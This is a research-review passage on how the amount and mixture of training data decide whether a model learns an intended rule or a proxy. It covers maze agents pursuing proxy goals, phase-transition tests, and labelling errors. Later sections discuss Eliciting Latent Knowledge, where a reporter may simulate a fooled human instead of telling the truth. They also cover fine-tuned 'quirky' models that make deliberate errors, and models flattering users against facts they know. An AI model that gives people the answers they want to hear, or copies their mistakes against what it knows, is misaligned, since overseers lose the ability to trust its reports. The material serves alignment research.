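They tried values of *p* from 0.001% to 10%, along with 0% and 100% for comparison. A program generated new levels throughout training, which lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese worlds and 400 million in the third. Below the thresholds in the table, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, but they scored low on disambiguating levels because they competently pursued the proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough in CoinRun, but they had not tried smaller positive fractions.

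Even a small *p* can produce many disambiguating levels. Each round of training used 256 new levels and 32,768 steps, so 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels. At *p* = 1%, the mouse in the first world met roughly 16,000 levels with the cheese away from the corner and still had not learned to go to the cheese reliably. An ideal learner choosing between "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" would need very few such levels, because the reward contains no errors.

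Some agents followed neither rule everywhere. In the first world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent from each setting with the cheese in every open square of a single maze. As *p* rose, the agents found the cheese in more of these positions, though some agents failed to find it in certain positions. An agent's behaviour on a few disambiguating levels is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves on the others.

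The thresholds also depend on how the agent's input represents the game. The input is a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. In the dish world, six grids showed the dish and only one showed the cheese, to make the proxy easier to learn. With a single dish grid, ordinary training worked fairly well even at small values of *p*, but extra grids made it much more likely to fail. The 1% threshold therefore applies to one way of presenting the game, and other tasks could have very different thresholds.

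### Training for longer on the same mixture

Because the levels were always new, longer training also meant more data from the same mixture. In the dish world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. At *p* = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. The extra training helped less and less at lower values of *p*, and did not solve the problem there. But at *p* = 0.01%, 1,500 million steps include only about 1,200 disambiguating levels, fewer than the roughly 1,600 that had been too few after 200 million steps at 0.1%.

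This is the closest the agent experiments come to changing only the amount of data. They can't separate the effect of more levels from the effect of more network updates, and each setting had only three runs.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider the benefit of longer training consistent with their Theorem 1. As described earlier, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training accepts any policy within ε of the best average reward, it can accept a policy that pursues only the proxy goal whenever *p* ≤ ε.

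The theorem also shows how badly such a policy can do after deployment. Suppose a larger fraction β of the levels is distinguishing after deployment, and in each of them some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than *C*. The accepted policy's average true reward can then be more than β*C* below the best possible. For example, if *p* is 1%, ε is 2%, β is 90% and *C* is 0.8, a policy that loses at most 0.01 on average during training can lose more than 0.72 after deployment.

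Longer training can help by reducing ε, the shortfall at which training stops. The theorem doesn't predict the thresholds of 1% and 10%, because it doesn't determine which acceptable policy training will find. It also doesn't account for how the input presents the dish, which affects what a network learns easily but not which policies are nearly optimal.

### Finding the informative levels

Developers can make better use of the disambiguating levels that appear instead of generating more levels. A mouse that always heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, because it misses a reward it could have earned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that search for high-regret levels and don't require developers to know the proxy goal. One stores these levels and repeatedly trains the model on them. The other also slightly edits the stored levels to produce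 similar ones.

In the corner world, both methods worked at *p* = 1%, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. The editing method did best when given the highest achievable reward for every level. With that information, it worked in all three worlds at every positive *p* tested, down to 0.001%.

Outside simple games, nobody knows the highest achievable reward for every level. A more practical version of the editing method uses the highest reward the agent has obtained on each level. In the keys-and-chests environment, this version did worse than ordinary training. Disambiguating levels there contain few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance, and the method underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

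High regret is also different from low reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels with the lowest reward instead, agents did badly even on ordinary levels. In the corner world, up to about 80% of the stored levels were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no agent could learn anything from them.

Selecting levels by regret raises the fraction of disambiguating levels in the training data, so its success is evidence about the effect of the data's mixture, not its quantity. It also relies on disambiguating levels turning up. If *p* is zero, storing levels can't help, although edits that moved the cheese did produce the intended behaviour. The reward must also be correct on the rare levels, because training on them more often will reinforce any mistake the designers made there.

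### What each experiment changed

| Comparison | Amount of data | Mixture | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues, RoBERTa, 1 million to 10 million words | Changed | Same | Network size, training steps |
| RoBERTa, 10 million to 1 billion words | Changed | Same | Training steps |
| RoBERTa, 1 billion to about 30 billion words | Changed | Changed | Training by another group |
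| RoBERTa, *p* from 0% to 1% in fine-tuning | Same | Changed | None |
| Warstadt and colleagues, BabyLM, OPT-125M, 10 million to 100 million words | Changed | Same | About ten times as many updates |
| Qin and colleagues, share of centre-embedded sentences and variety of structures | Same | Changed | None |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, *p* from 0% to 100% | Same | Changed | None |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, longer training | Changed | Same | More updates |

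In three comparisons, the data grew while the mixture and the network stayed the same, and each model moved toward the intended rule. RoBERTa needed fewer disambiguating examples after more pretraining, OPT-125M's score rose slightly, and the mouse gradually stopped going to the dish when *p* was 0.1%. In each comparison, the models with more data also tended to receive more updates. Changing the mixture had larger and more consistent effects.

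None of these experiments held *p* fixed at a positive value during fine-tuning while increasing the number of labelled examples. Doing so would test more directly whether quantity alone can change the rule a model learns, and the tasks that Warstadt and colleagues built for RoBERTa would suit this test well. An experimenter could, for example, fix *p* at 0.3% and fine-tune on 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sentences, with the same number of updates each time.

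### The coin on a line

No theory yet predicts thresholds like these for a trained network, even in the one-dimensional coin game that Levine poses as an open problem. In this game, a two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate optimal play, and the coin's position is random in a fraction of the training episodes. A solution would give the probability that the network moves right when the coin is to the left, as a function of that fraction, the network's width and how the input encodes the game.

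For a linear policy, the encoding decides the outcome, and a small example shows how. Let *d* be the number of steps from the player to the coin, with a negative value if the coin is to the left. The input consists of the number 1 and the number *sd*, where *s* is a scale that the designer chooses. The policy moves right if

*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*sd* > 0.

A policy that uses only *w*<sub>1</sub> always goes right, while one that uses only *w*<sub>2</sub> goes to the coin. If the coin is always to the right in training, both policies fit perfectly. The logistic loss, the usual choice for such problems, keeps falling as the margin between the two answers widens, so a long training run turns the weights towards the direction with the widest margin, wherever they started. If the closest coin in training is one step away, *w*<sub>2</sub> ends up *s* times as large as *w*<sub>1</sub>,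 and the policy moves right whenever 1 + *s*<sup>2</sup>*d* is positive.

With *s* = 1, the policy goes left whenever the coin is at least two steps to the left, so it follows the coin almost everywhere. With *s* = 0.1, it goes right unless the coin is more than 100 steps to the left, so on a line of 50 squares it would always go right. The game and the training episodes are the same in both cases, and only the units of one input differ.

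This result changes if some training episodes distinguish the two rules by placing the coin one step to the left. The direction with the widest margin then has *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0, and the policy follows the coin for every *s*. In the long run, this happens no matter how rare those episodes are, but training may take much longer when they are very rare.

Hidden units make the problem harder because the loss can have several solutions, and the starting weights can affect which one training reaches. Levine notes that standard approximations for infinitely wide networks give the same answer as the linear case if their assumptions hold.

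Levine's version of the problem has no variable for the number of training episodes, so a solution would show only how the learned rule depends on the data mixture. To learn whether quantity alone can change the rule, we would also need to calculate the same probability as the number of episodes grows and the mixture stays fixed.

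## How can a true jump be told from a fast but smooth change?

A steep learning curve can come from a jump from one rule to another, a continuous transition (which grows from zero), or a smooth cross-over. Experimenters can tell these apart by repeating the experiment at several sizes, looking at individual runs, starting training from different weights, and changing the measure of success.

### Larger systems should change more abruptly

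In a true transition, whether first-order or continuous, the change happens over a narrower range of sample ratios as the system grows. In a cross-over, the range stops shrinking.

*Finite size scaling in neural networks* (Nadler and Fink, 1997) shows how to plot this for a related problem, fitting α*N* random inputs with coin-flip labels using a perceptron. With *N* continuous weights, the share of datasets that the perceptron can fit equals the probability of getting fewer than *N* heads in α*N* − 1 coin tosses. The expected number of heads is about α*N*/2, so the share drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around α = 2. At α = 2, the share is exactly one half for every *N*, and the drop is steeper for larger *N*. The share falls from 90% to 10% as α rises by 0.36 with 100 weights, and by 0.036 with 10,000 weights. If we plot the share against (α − 2)√*N* instead of α, the curves for different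 sizes nearly coincide.

As the number of weights *N* grows, the change approaches its final position faster than it narrows. Korutcheva and Tonchev found in *Finite Size Scaling of Perceptron* that the steepest point of the curve is about 1/*N* from its final position, or 0.01 with 100 weights. The rate of narrowing varies between models. *Critical Window of The Symmetric Perceptron* (2022) describes a perceptron whose transition spans a roughly constant number of examples at any size, so its width in α shrinks as 1/*N* instead of 1/√*N*.

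Small systems can give a clean result that is wrong. Nadler and Fink checked every possible perceptron with up to 30 weights of ±1. Their curves for different sizes coincided after rescaling and gave a limit of 0.796 ± 0.010 examples per weight, although the replica method had given 0.833. Schröder and Urbanczik, in *Comment on "Finite Size Scaling in Neural Networks"*, objected that such small sizes can't support the extrapolation. If the limit were 0.796, larger perceptrons should fit a smaller share of datasets at 0.81 examples per weight, but the share rose slightly, from 66.6% with 21 weights to 67.0% with 42. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, completed a proof that the limit is about 0.833, subject to a numerical condition that plots support, which would put the earlier estimate off by nearly four times its stated error.

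Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to clock addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They kept the transformer the same and enlarged the clock from 53 hours to 251, then up to 397 in a follow-up. For each clock, they trained networks on 10 or 11 different fractions of the possible sums, using 50 networks with different random seeds for each fraction. They measured how much of the variation in a network's internal activity lay in its five strongest directions. This proportion rises when a network replaces a memorised table with the regular pattern of the rule.

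The change sharpened as the clock grew. For a statistic based on the spread between seeds, the curves for all sizes crossed at nearly the same share of sums, about 39% in the main experiment and 42% in the follow-up. The largest variation between seeds also kept growing with the clock. In the follow-up, a formula with unlimited growth made the observed values about 4,400 times as likely as a formula that levels off did.

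This is good evidence against a cross-over, although it compares only two formulas on six clock sizes. It is weaker evidence about how much data is needed, because training stopped at 40,000 steps, so the boundary may partly reflect how fast these networks learn. On a clock with 113 hours, 39% is about 5,000 sums, whereas some of Varma and colleagues' networks learned the rule from 2,000 or fewer when they trained for much longer.

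### Individual runs should split into two groups

At a first-order transition, both solutions exist, so each run should end near one or the other. As the dataset grows, the average score across runs on disambiguating examples may rise smoothly even though each network scores either 0% or 100%.

Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, trained perceptrons with continuous weights, whose error falls smoothly, without a jump. The variation in error between training sets shrank towards zero as the number of inputs grew. So if large networks still disagree strongly with one another, that suggests a cause other than ordinary sampling noise.

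In one experiment from the most thorough study of such splits, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 networks on each of several mixtures of sentences in Qin and colleagues' question-forming task. When 10% of the sentences favoured the intended rule, average accuracy on disambiguating questions jumped from near 0% to about 80%, but the individual networks fell into two groups, one at 0% and the other between 80% and 100%.

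A second experiment used 200 transformers of each size, trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The most common score jumped at a certain size. The average score and the share of successful networks rose much more gradually, apart from one sudden change between two and three layers, when successful networks first appeared. A researcher who trained one network of each size could see either a jump or a steady improvement, depending on the random seeds.

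Zhao and colleagues conclude that an apparently sudden ability can come from a gradual change in the probability of learning it. A split between runs therefore doesn't establish a transition by itself. In the grammar task, runs still split when 90% or even 100% of the sentences favoured the intended rule, so the split doesn't locate a threshold either. For a true jump, the range over which most runs switch from one rule to the other must also narrow as size increases. These experiments varied the mixture of data and the size of the network, not the amount of data.

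A continuous transition can also produce two groups if the problem has a symmetry. In Biehl and colleagues' two-unit committee machine, the student's first unit can copy either of the teacher's units. The two groups of students start out identical and move apart as data accumulates, whereas at a first-order transition the second group is already far from the first when it appears. Bi and colleagues left open which kind of transition occurs in clock addition because, at the largest sizes, one statistic pointed to a first-order transition but the 50 seeds formed a single group.

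Finding a split takes many runs. With three runs per setting, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, an even split goes unnoticed one time in four because all three runs land in the same group. If only one run in ten ends in the smaller group, the chance of missing the split is 73% with three runs and about 0.5% with 50.

### The starting point should matter

Comparing different starting points can distinguish a first-order transition from a continuous one, which narrowing can't do. *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024) describes student networks that try to recover a teacher's hidden pattern from examples. If the network's units interact in pairs, the transition is continuous, and above the threshold the student can recover the pattern from any starting point. If they interact in groups of three or more, the transition is first-order, and a student that starts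 with no information about the pattern can stay that way even though the recovered pattern is also a stable solution.

To test for this with competing rules, we could train one group of networks on data that only the intended rule fits, and another on data with *p* = 0 until they follow the spurious rule. We would then train both groups on the same mixed dataset, and repeat this with larger and larger datasets. If the groups still follow different rules over some range of dataset sizes, we should keep training them on the same data. If the difference disappears, one group was learning slowly, but if it remains, this suggests that both rules are stable at those sizes, as they are around a first-order transition.

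### The jump should survive a different metric

Some sudden improvements come from how researchers score answers. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued this about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent and the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Meanwhile, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from five to three to one.

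Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on models from the GPT-3 family that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy seemed to jump at a certain model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly as models grew. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities.

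Critics accept part of this, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that one part of the BIG-Bench analysis used a very strict cutoff for what counts as sudden. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models and compared their scores on 12 sets of questions with their pretraining loss. On four of these sets, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave the correct choice, and the threshold remained. Below that loss, though, performance improved gradually, which looks more like the start of a continuous transition than a jump.

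*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and that it is unsettled which of the others reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

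The same artefact can affect tests of competing rules. Suppose a model always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. If its probability for the intended answer rises from 45% to 55% on every disambiguating example, its score goes from 0% to 100%. Experimenters can avoid this by recording the probabilities as well as the answers. They should also score different kinds of examples separately, because pooling easy and hard cases can create an apparent threshold, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

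### Smooth averages can hide steps

The wrong metric can also hide a sudden change. The average loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve as its training data grows. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, in more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stays high for a while, drops over a short interval, and then levels off. The drops happen at different points for different tokens, many early and progressively fewer later, so averaging them produces a smooth curve.

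One set of 50 runs varied the amount of text from 1 billion to 35 billion tokens for a model with 290 million parameters, and the steps also appeared as the amount of text increased. Wang and colleagues tuned the training settings for each amount, so the runs don't completely isolate the effect of quantity. They also don't show that each step is a true transition, because the S-shaped curve that fits the steps is smooth and nobody has tested whether the steps narrow with size.

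Three runs with different seeds learned the same example tokens at similar times, unlike the grammar networks that followed opposite rules after the same training. This is likely because ordinary text rewards only one prediction for most tokens, while both grammar rules fit every training question.

A smooth overall loss is poor evidence that a model has kept the same rule. If the examples that distinguish the rules make up only 0.1% of the text, even a complete switch on them barely changes the average loss.

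### What the experiments on competing rules have tested

In the table, a dash marks a test that the experiments did not include.

| Experiment | Narrows with size | Runs split | Start matters | Holds in a continuous measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock addition, memorising or the rule (Varma and colleagues, Bi and colleagues) | Yes | No clear split | Yes | Yes |
| Attention to position or meaning (Cui and colleagues) | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
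| Averaging or copying tokens (Lavie and colleagues) | – | No | – | Yes |
| Question grammar (Zhao and colleagues) | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Grammar or surface cues (Warstadt and colleagues) | – | – | – | – |
| Mouse in a maze (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | – | – | – | – |

Only clock addition has passed the narrowing test, and in that task the alternative to the rule is a memorised table, not a shortcut. Cui and colleagues compared their attention model with a theory for infinite size, but their runs from random starts at different sizes all used the same sample ratio. No single test is decisive, as Lavie and colleagues' result shows. Their networks changed mechanism abruptly and all reached the best solution, so the absence of a split may only mean that training never got trapped.

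The RoBERTa and mouse experiments are the closest to the safety question, but they have the least evidence of a true jump. Each used at most three runs per setting and computed its scores by counting answers or rewards. The sharp changes they report could be first-order transitions, cross-overs or artifacts of the scoring.

### Why a steep smooth change matters too

The distinction may not matter to a developer who tests a model at only a few dataset sizes. In the earlier example of two regions that trade places near 117,000 examples, the odds go from 1:100 to 100:1 between 112,000 and 122,000. A developer who tests at 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 examples couldn't tell this change from an instantaneous one, and in either case couldn't predict the third result from the first two.

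All-or-nothing scores can also be the right measure of safety. An agent that follows the intended rule 90% of the time at each step completes ten independent steps without a lapse only about 35% of the time. A sudden rise in such a score means the agent completes the whole task safely more often, even if the model's internal workings changed gradually.

The kind of change matters more when the developer decides what to do next. In a smooth change, the probability of the intended answer starts to rise before the model's answers change, so measuring it can give early warning. Training the existing model on more data should also keep helping. Near a first-order transition, a trapped model may show no such improvement until the spinodal, even though a new model trained on the same data may already follow the intended rule. Developers can check for this inexpensively by training a few new models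 from different starting weights, without building larger systems.

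## Can more data move a model away from the intended rule?

In most of the examples so far, the labels were correct apart from random noise, so more data favoured the intended rule. Under Bayes' theorem, each example shifts the odds towards whichever rule gave its label the higher probability, even if the designers intended a different one. So if labellers make predictable mistakes, the rule "predict what the labeller will say" fits the labels better than the intended rule, and enough data will favour it.

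More data can move a model away from the intended rule only if the labelling mistakes are predictable. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn, so they slow learning without changing which rule it learns. But if a labeller always accepts well-made fakes as genuine, a model can learn to do the same.

### Three rules in turn

Suppose the labels have the same 10% random noise as in the earlier calculation with two rules, so each deciding example contributes 1.76 nats on average. There are now three candidates:

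- The shortcut has the highest prior probability.
- The intended rule starts 2,000 nats behind the shortcut and differs from it on 1% of examples.
- Copying the labeller starts 2,000 nats behind the intended rule. It differs from that rule on 0.5% of examples, where the labeller is systematically wrong.

Suppose also that the shortcut is right wherever the labeller is wrong. As before, the intended rule overtakes the shortcut at about 114,000 examples, of which about 1,138 distinguish the two rules. Copying the labeller overtakes the intended rule at about 228,000 examples, because the examples that distinguish those two are half as common.

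| Number of examples | Leading rule | Agreement with new labels from the same labellers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 114,000 | Shortcut | 88.8% | 99% |
| 114,000 to 228,000 | Intended rule | 89.6% | 100% |
| Above 228,000 | Copying the labeller | 90.0% | 99.5% |

A developer who tests the model on held-out labels from the same labellers will see its score rise at both switches, even though the second switch makes its answers worse. The loss of half a percentage point could also become much larger after deployment if the cases that labellers get wrong are more common there.

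The second switch is nearly as abrupt as the first. The expected odds go from 1:100 to 100:1 over about 1,050 examples, although random sampling typically shifts the switch about 8,400 examples earlier or later.

The intended rule keeps its lead over copying until the dataset contains about 1,138 predictable mistakes, however large the dataset is. If labellers are systematically wrong on 0.1% of examples, the dataset reaches that number at about 1.14 million examples. If they are wrong on 1%, it does so at 114,000 examples, just when the intended rule would have overtaken the shortcut, so the intended rule never leads. Collecting more data at the same error rate always brings the model closer to the switch to copying.

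The location of the mistakes also matters. Suppose the labellers sometimes use the shortcut themselves, so that all their systematic mistakes are on examples where the shortcut fails. Half of the examples that separate the shortcut from the intended rule are then labelled with the shortcut's answer. Together, these examples favour neither rule, so the learner never adopts the intended one. It switches directly from the shortcut to copying the labeller at about 455,000 examples.

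### Honest answers and predicted answers

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) raises this problem for a model trained both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. People supply the training answers, and only for questions they can answer reliably. The hope is that the model learns to report what it believes, even on questions that people couldn't answer. It might instead learn to give whatever answer scores well, for example by predicting what a person would say.

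Christiano gives two reasons why the model might learn the second policy. First, if the training answers contain predictable errors, that policy would get a lower loss than honesty. Second, a model that already has to predict people can reuse that ability, whereas answering honestly may require it to learn a new way to translate its internal model of the world into language.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, develops this into a more detailed example in which a hypothetical AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted videos. Some plans might lead to a video of a safe diamond because someone has tampered with the camera, so the developers train a second part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is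 the diamond still on the pedestal?"

One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates the model's internal information about the vault into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both answer correctly when a person can tell what happened, but they differ when the tampering is too sophisticated for a person to notice.

Christiano and colleagues point out that if the labeller ever makes a mistake, training would favour the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake. Without mistakes, the two reporters give the same answers on the whole training set. The disambiguating fraction *p* is then zero, and more examples of the same kind provide no direct evidence for one reporter over the other.

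The report mostly sets labelling errors aside, for four reasons. There are many plausible ways to make errors so rare that the training set contains none. The problem already seems hard without errors. A method that reliably produced honest reporters from perfect data would probably still work with some mistakes in the data. And starting with the simpler problem is easier.

The error rate a method can tolerate depends on the size of the dataset. In the three-rule example, the margin was 1,138 predictable mistakes, which would be ample in a carefully checked set of 10,000 answers. In a set of 10 million, it would allow an error rate of only about 0.01%. A method could therefore tolerate the mistakes in a small trial but no longer tolerate them when a developer scales up the same labelling process.

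### Which rule starts with the advantage

The intended rule led for a while only because copying the labeller started with a lower prior probability. If copying is the simpler rule, the intended rule never leads. For example, if copying started 1,000 nats ahead of the intended rule instead of 2,000 behind, it would overtake the shortcut at about 38,000 examples.

Researchers disagree about whether answering as well as possible is a simpler policy than modelling a person and repeating that person's mistakes. According to Christiano, many optimists among machine-learning researchers have the intuition that it is, and expect sufficiently capable models to come to report their beliefs honestly. Many alignment researchers, he says, are very sceptical that models will do so.

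In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, considers whether a mimic is simpler than an honest model. The mimic seems simpler because it only has to look up what its model of the world predicts a person will say, without interpreting the question, while an honest model needs a complete translation from its internal concepts into natural language. But a model of the world that includes people should already contain a lot of information about language, which an honest model could reuse. Hubinger thinks this could plausibly cancel the mimic's advantage.

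Hubinger also gives two cases in which it might not. The model might represent people as collections of neurons, which would make the meanings of words hard to extract. Or it might represent human reasoning at a higher level, with its biases built in. The easiest translation to extract would then include those biases, and the supposedly honest model would make the same mistakes as the mimic.

Christiano and colleagues construct a case where the human simulator is clearly simpler than the direct translator, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The AI represents the state of every cell. People know only about larger objects, which are patterns of cells, and how those objects usually move. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern for every object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells in a pattern. The human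 simulator needs only the rules people use to predict how objects behave, and the complexity of those rules grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator can therefore be simpler and faster to run.

### Better labels and better copies

Better labels reduce the advantage of copying, but a model can then learn to copy the improved labelling process. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a person to operate the vault, attempt tampering that would fool an observer, and then label the result. This person knows what happened, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these examples wrong.

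A reporter that simulates a more careful observer could still get them right. If the operator might have exploited any of 100 software flaws, the reporter can check for all of them. It would fail only on tampering that relied on something no person understands. In the three-rule example, better labels eliminate one copying rule but leave another that is more complex and differs from the intended rule on fewer examples. Both differences extend the range of dataset sizes over which the intended rule leads. However, if the examples on which the new copying rule differs from the intended rule never appear in training, labels alone cannot eliminate it.

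Training data can favour a model of the labeller even when all the answers are correct. A reader replying to *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* noted that a question usually has many correct answers in different words. A model trained to reproduce the exact text has to predict which wording the person would choose, which requires a good understanding of how the person thinks. Christiano agreed and suggested training on comparisons instead, with a penalty only when one answer is unambiguously worse than another. This makes wording irrelevant and leaves out doubtful cases, but he said it still has many problems.

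### Evidence from language models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when, and only when, the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could usually recover the correct answer regardless of what the models output, especially in the middle layers. A network can therefore learn to reproduce someone's mistakes without losing the correct answer. But the name makes the mistakes unusually easy to predict, so the result gives little idea of how many ordinary labelling errors would have the same effect.

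More recent models also sometimes give answers that conflict with what they appear to know. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in settings designed to elicit dishonesty. Models changed their answers to please the user and contradicted facts they had stated correctly in response to neutral prompts. We would expect this behaviour from a model that had learned to say what people want to hear. But it could have other causes, and the comparison did not vary the amount of training data.

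Christiano proposed a test of whether honesty extends to questions that the labellers can't check. For example, developers could train a model to answer questions about the grammar and vocabulary of French sentences, then ask about their tone. In the replies to *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%. Christiano was more hopeful if the training also rewarded answers for being plausible and consistent with one another. These checks rule out many wrong ways of answering, and telling the truth might be the easiest way to pass them. The commenter objected that a model could be coherent but often inaccurate.

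An experimenter could test the effect of quantity by mislabelling a fixed share of the training examples in the same way and then enlarging the dataset. Based on the three-rule example, overall accuracy, measured against the correct labels, should first rise and later fall. Accuracy on the kind of case that was mislabelled would stay high until the model began to copy the wrong labels.

### When tests follow a different rule

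Theorists can calculate this effect exactly in a regression setting. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) study *concept shift*, where the training labels follow one rule and the test labels follow another. If we treat the test rule as the intended one, the difference between the two rules acts like systematic error in the training labels.

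Each rule is a list of coefficients, one for each input feature, and the correct output is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. The model learns by ridge regression, which fits the training examples while penalising large coefficients. Nguyen and colleagues always use the penalty that works best under the training rule. This excludes double descent, a better-known effect in which a poorly tuned model can get worse with more data.

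Let κ be the length of the intended coefficient list divided by the length of the training list, and θ the angle between them. If all features vary equally, the error at the two extremes, in units of the squared length of the training list, is

no data: κ<sup>2</sup>

unlimited data: 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ<sup>2</sup>

With no data, the model always outputs zero. With unlimited data, it learns the training rule perfectly. In between, the error moves steadily from the first value to the second, so more data helps if

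κ cos θ > 1/2

and hurts if κ cos θ is below 1/2. Random noise in the labels changes how quickly the error moves, but not its direction.

Suppose the labellers' rule equals the intended rule plus an unrelated pattern of errors, at right angles to it. Under the condition, more data then helps as long as the error pattern is shorter than the intended coefficient list. If it is half as long, κ cos θ is 0.8, and the model's error falls as data accumulates but levels off at a quarter of its starting value.

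This is more reassuring than the three-rule example because the model learns all the features at the same pace. It never learns the intended part of the labels before it learns the errors.

Features with unequal variances can create such a stage, because a model needs more data to learn the ones that vary less. Suppose half of the training signal comes from high-variance features and half from low-variance ones, and one of these halves stops predicting the test labels. The table shows an idealised case in which the model learns all the high-variance features before any of the low-variance ones. Errors in the table are fractions of the training signal.

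| Features that stop predicting | No data | High-variance features learned | All features learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-variance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High-variance | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the error falls and then rises as data is added, as in the three-rule example. In the second, it rises and then falls. Nguyen and colleagues found both patterns in their exact curves, but the changes were less extreme because the two kinds of learning overlap.

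They also tested the theory on transformers that learn a regression rule from examples in the prompt. The examples followed one rule, but the experimenters scored the final answer by another. More data here means more examples in the prompt, not more training. Adding examples reduced the error when the two rules differed slightly and increased it when they differed a lot. The results agreed well with the formula, even though the transformers worked with only 32 features and the theory assumes very many.

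In a further test, they trained simple linear classifiers on up to 60,000 images of digits or clothing. They then shuffled the low-variance features between test images, so these features no longer indicated the right answer. When few features remained reliable, classifiers trained on more images did worse. The training images all came from the same source, so the test comes close to isolating the effect of quantity. The change was gradual, with no jump from one rule to another.

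### A spurious feature that improves the test score

Even with correct labels, a model can do better on ordinary tests by relying on a spurious feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study inputs with a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue background behind it. The label depends only on the core part, plus random noise, but the two parts are correlated. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and calculate how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label.

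With more examples than features and no penalty on the coefficients, linear regression does not rely on the background on average. Its coefficients equal the true ones plus an error from label noise, and that error is as likely to be positive as negative.

A ridge penalty changes this because spreading weight over two correlated features makes the sum of squared coefficients smaller. Suppose there is one core and one spurious feature, with a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature plus noise. Bombari and Mondelli's formula summarises the amount of data and the ridge penalty in a single effective penalty, which gives these coefficients:

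| Effective penalty | Core coefficient | Spurious coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A very large penalty reduces reliance on the spurious feature only by shrinking all the coefficients, which leaves the model barely able to predict anything. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary held-out data will therefore choose a model that relies partly on the background.

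This choice leads to errors when the correlation disappears. If the outputs and correct answers both have a variance of 1 and the measure of reliance is 0.6, the average squared error on inputs with unrelated backgrounds is at least 0.4.

The effect of more data depends on whether developers retune the penalty as the dataset grows. If they keep it fixed relative to the average loss per example, the effective penalty falls towards that fixed value but not below it, so some reliance remains however large the dataset becomes. If they retune it for each dataset, the best value usually shrinks as data accumulates. In Nguyen and colleagues' model with equal variances, for example, it halves when the number of examples doubles. More data then moves the model towards the intended rule, as we would expect when the labels contain no systematic errors.

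Networks with many more parameters than examples can rely on spurious features even with no explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Such a network behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty whose size depends on the activation function. With 800 input numbers and 2,000 examples, a standard activation function gives an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the network relied noticeably on the spurious feature. An activation function closer to linear gives a penalty of about 0.005, and that network hardly relied on the feature at all. In their formula, the effective penalty is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so more data weakens it too.

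### A handful of marked images

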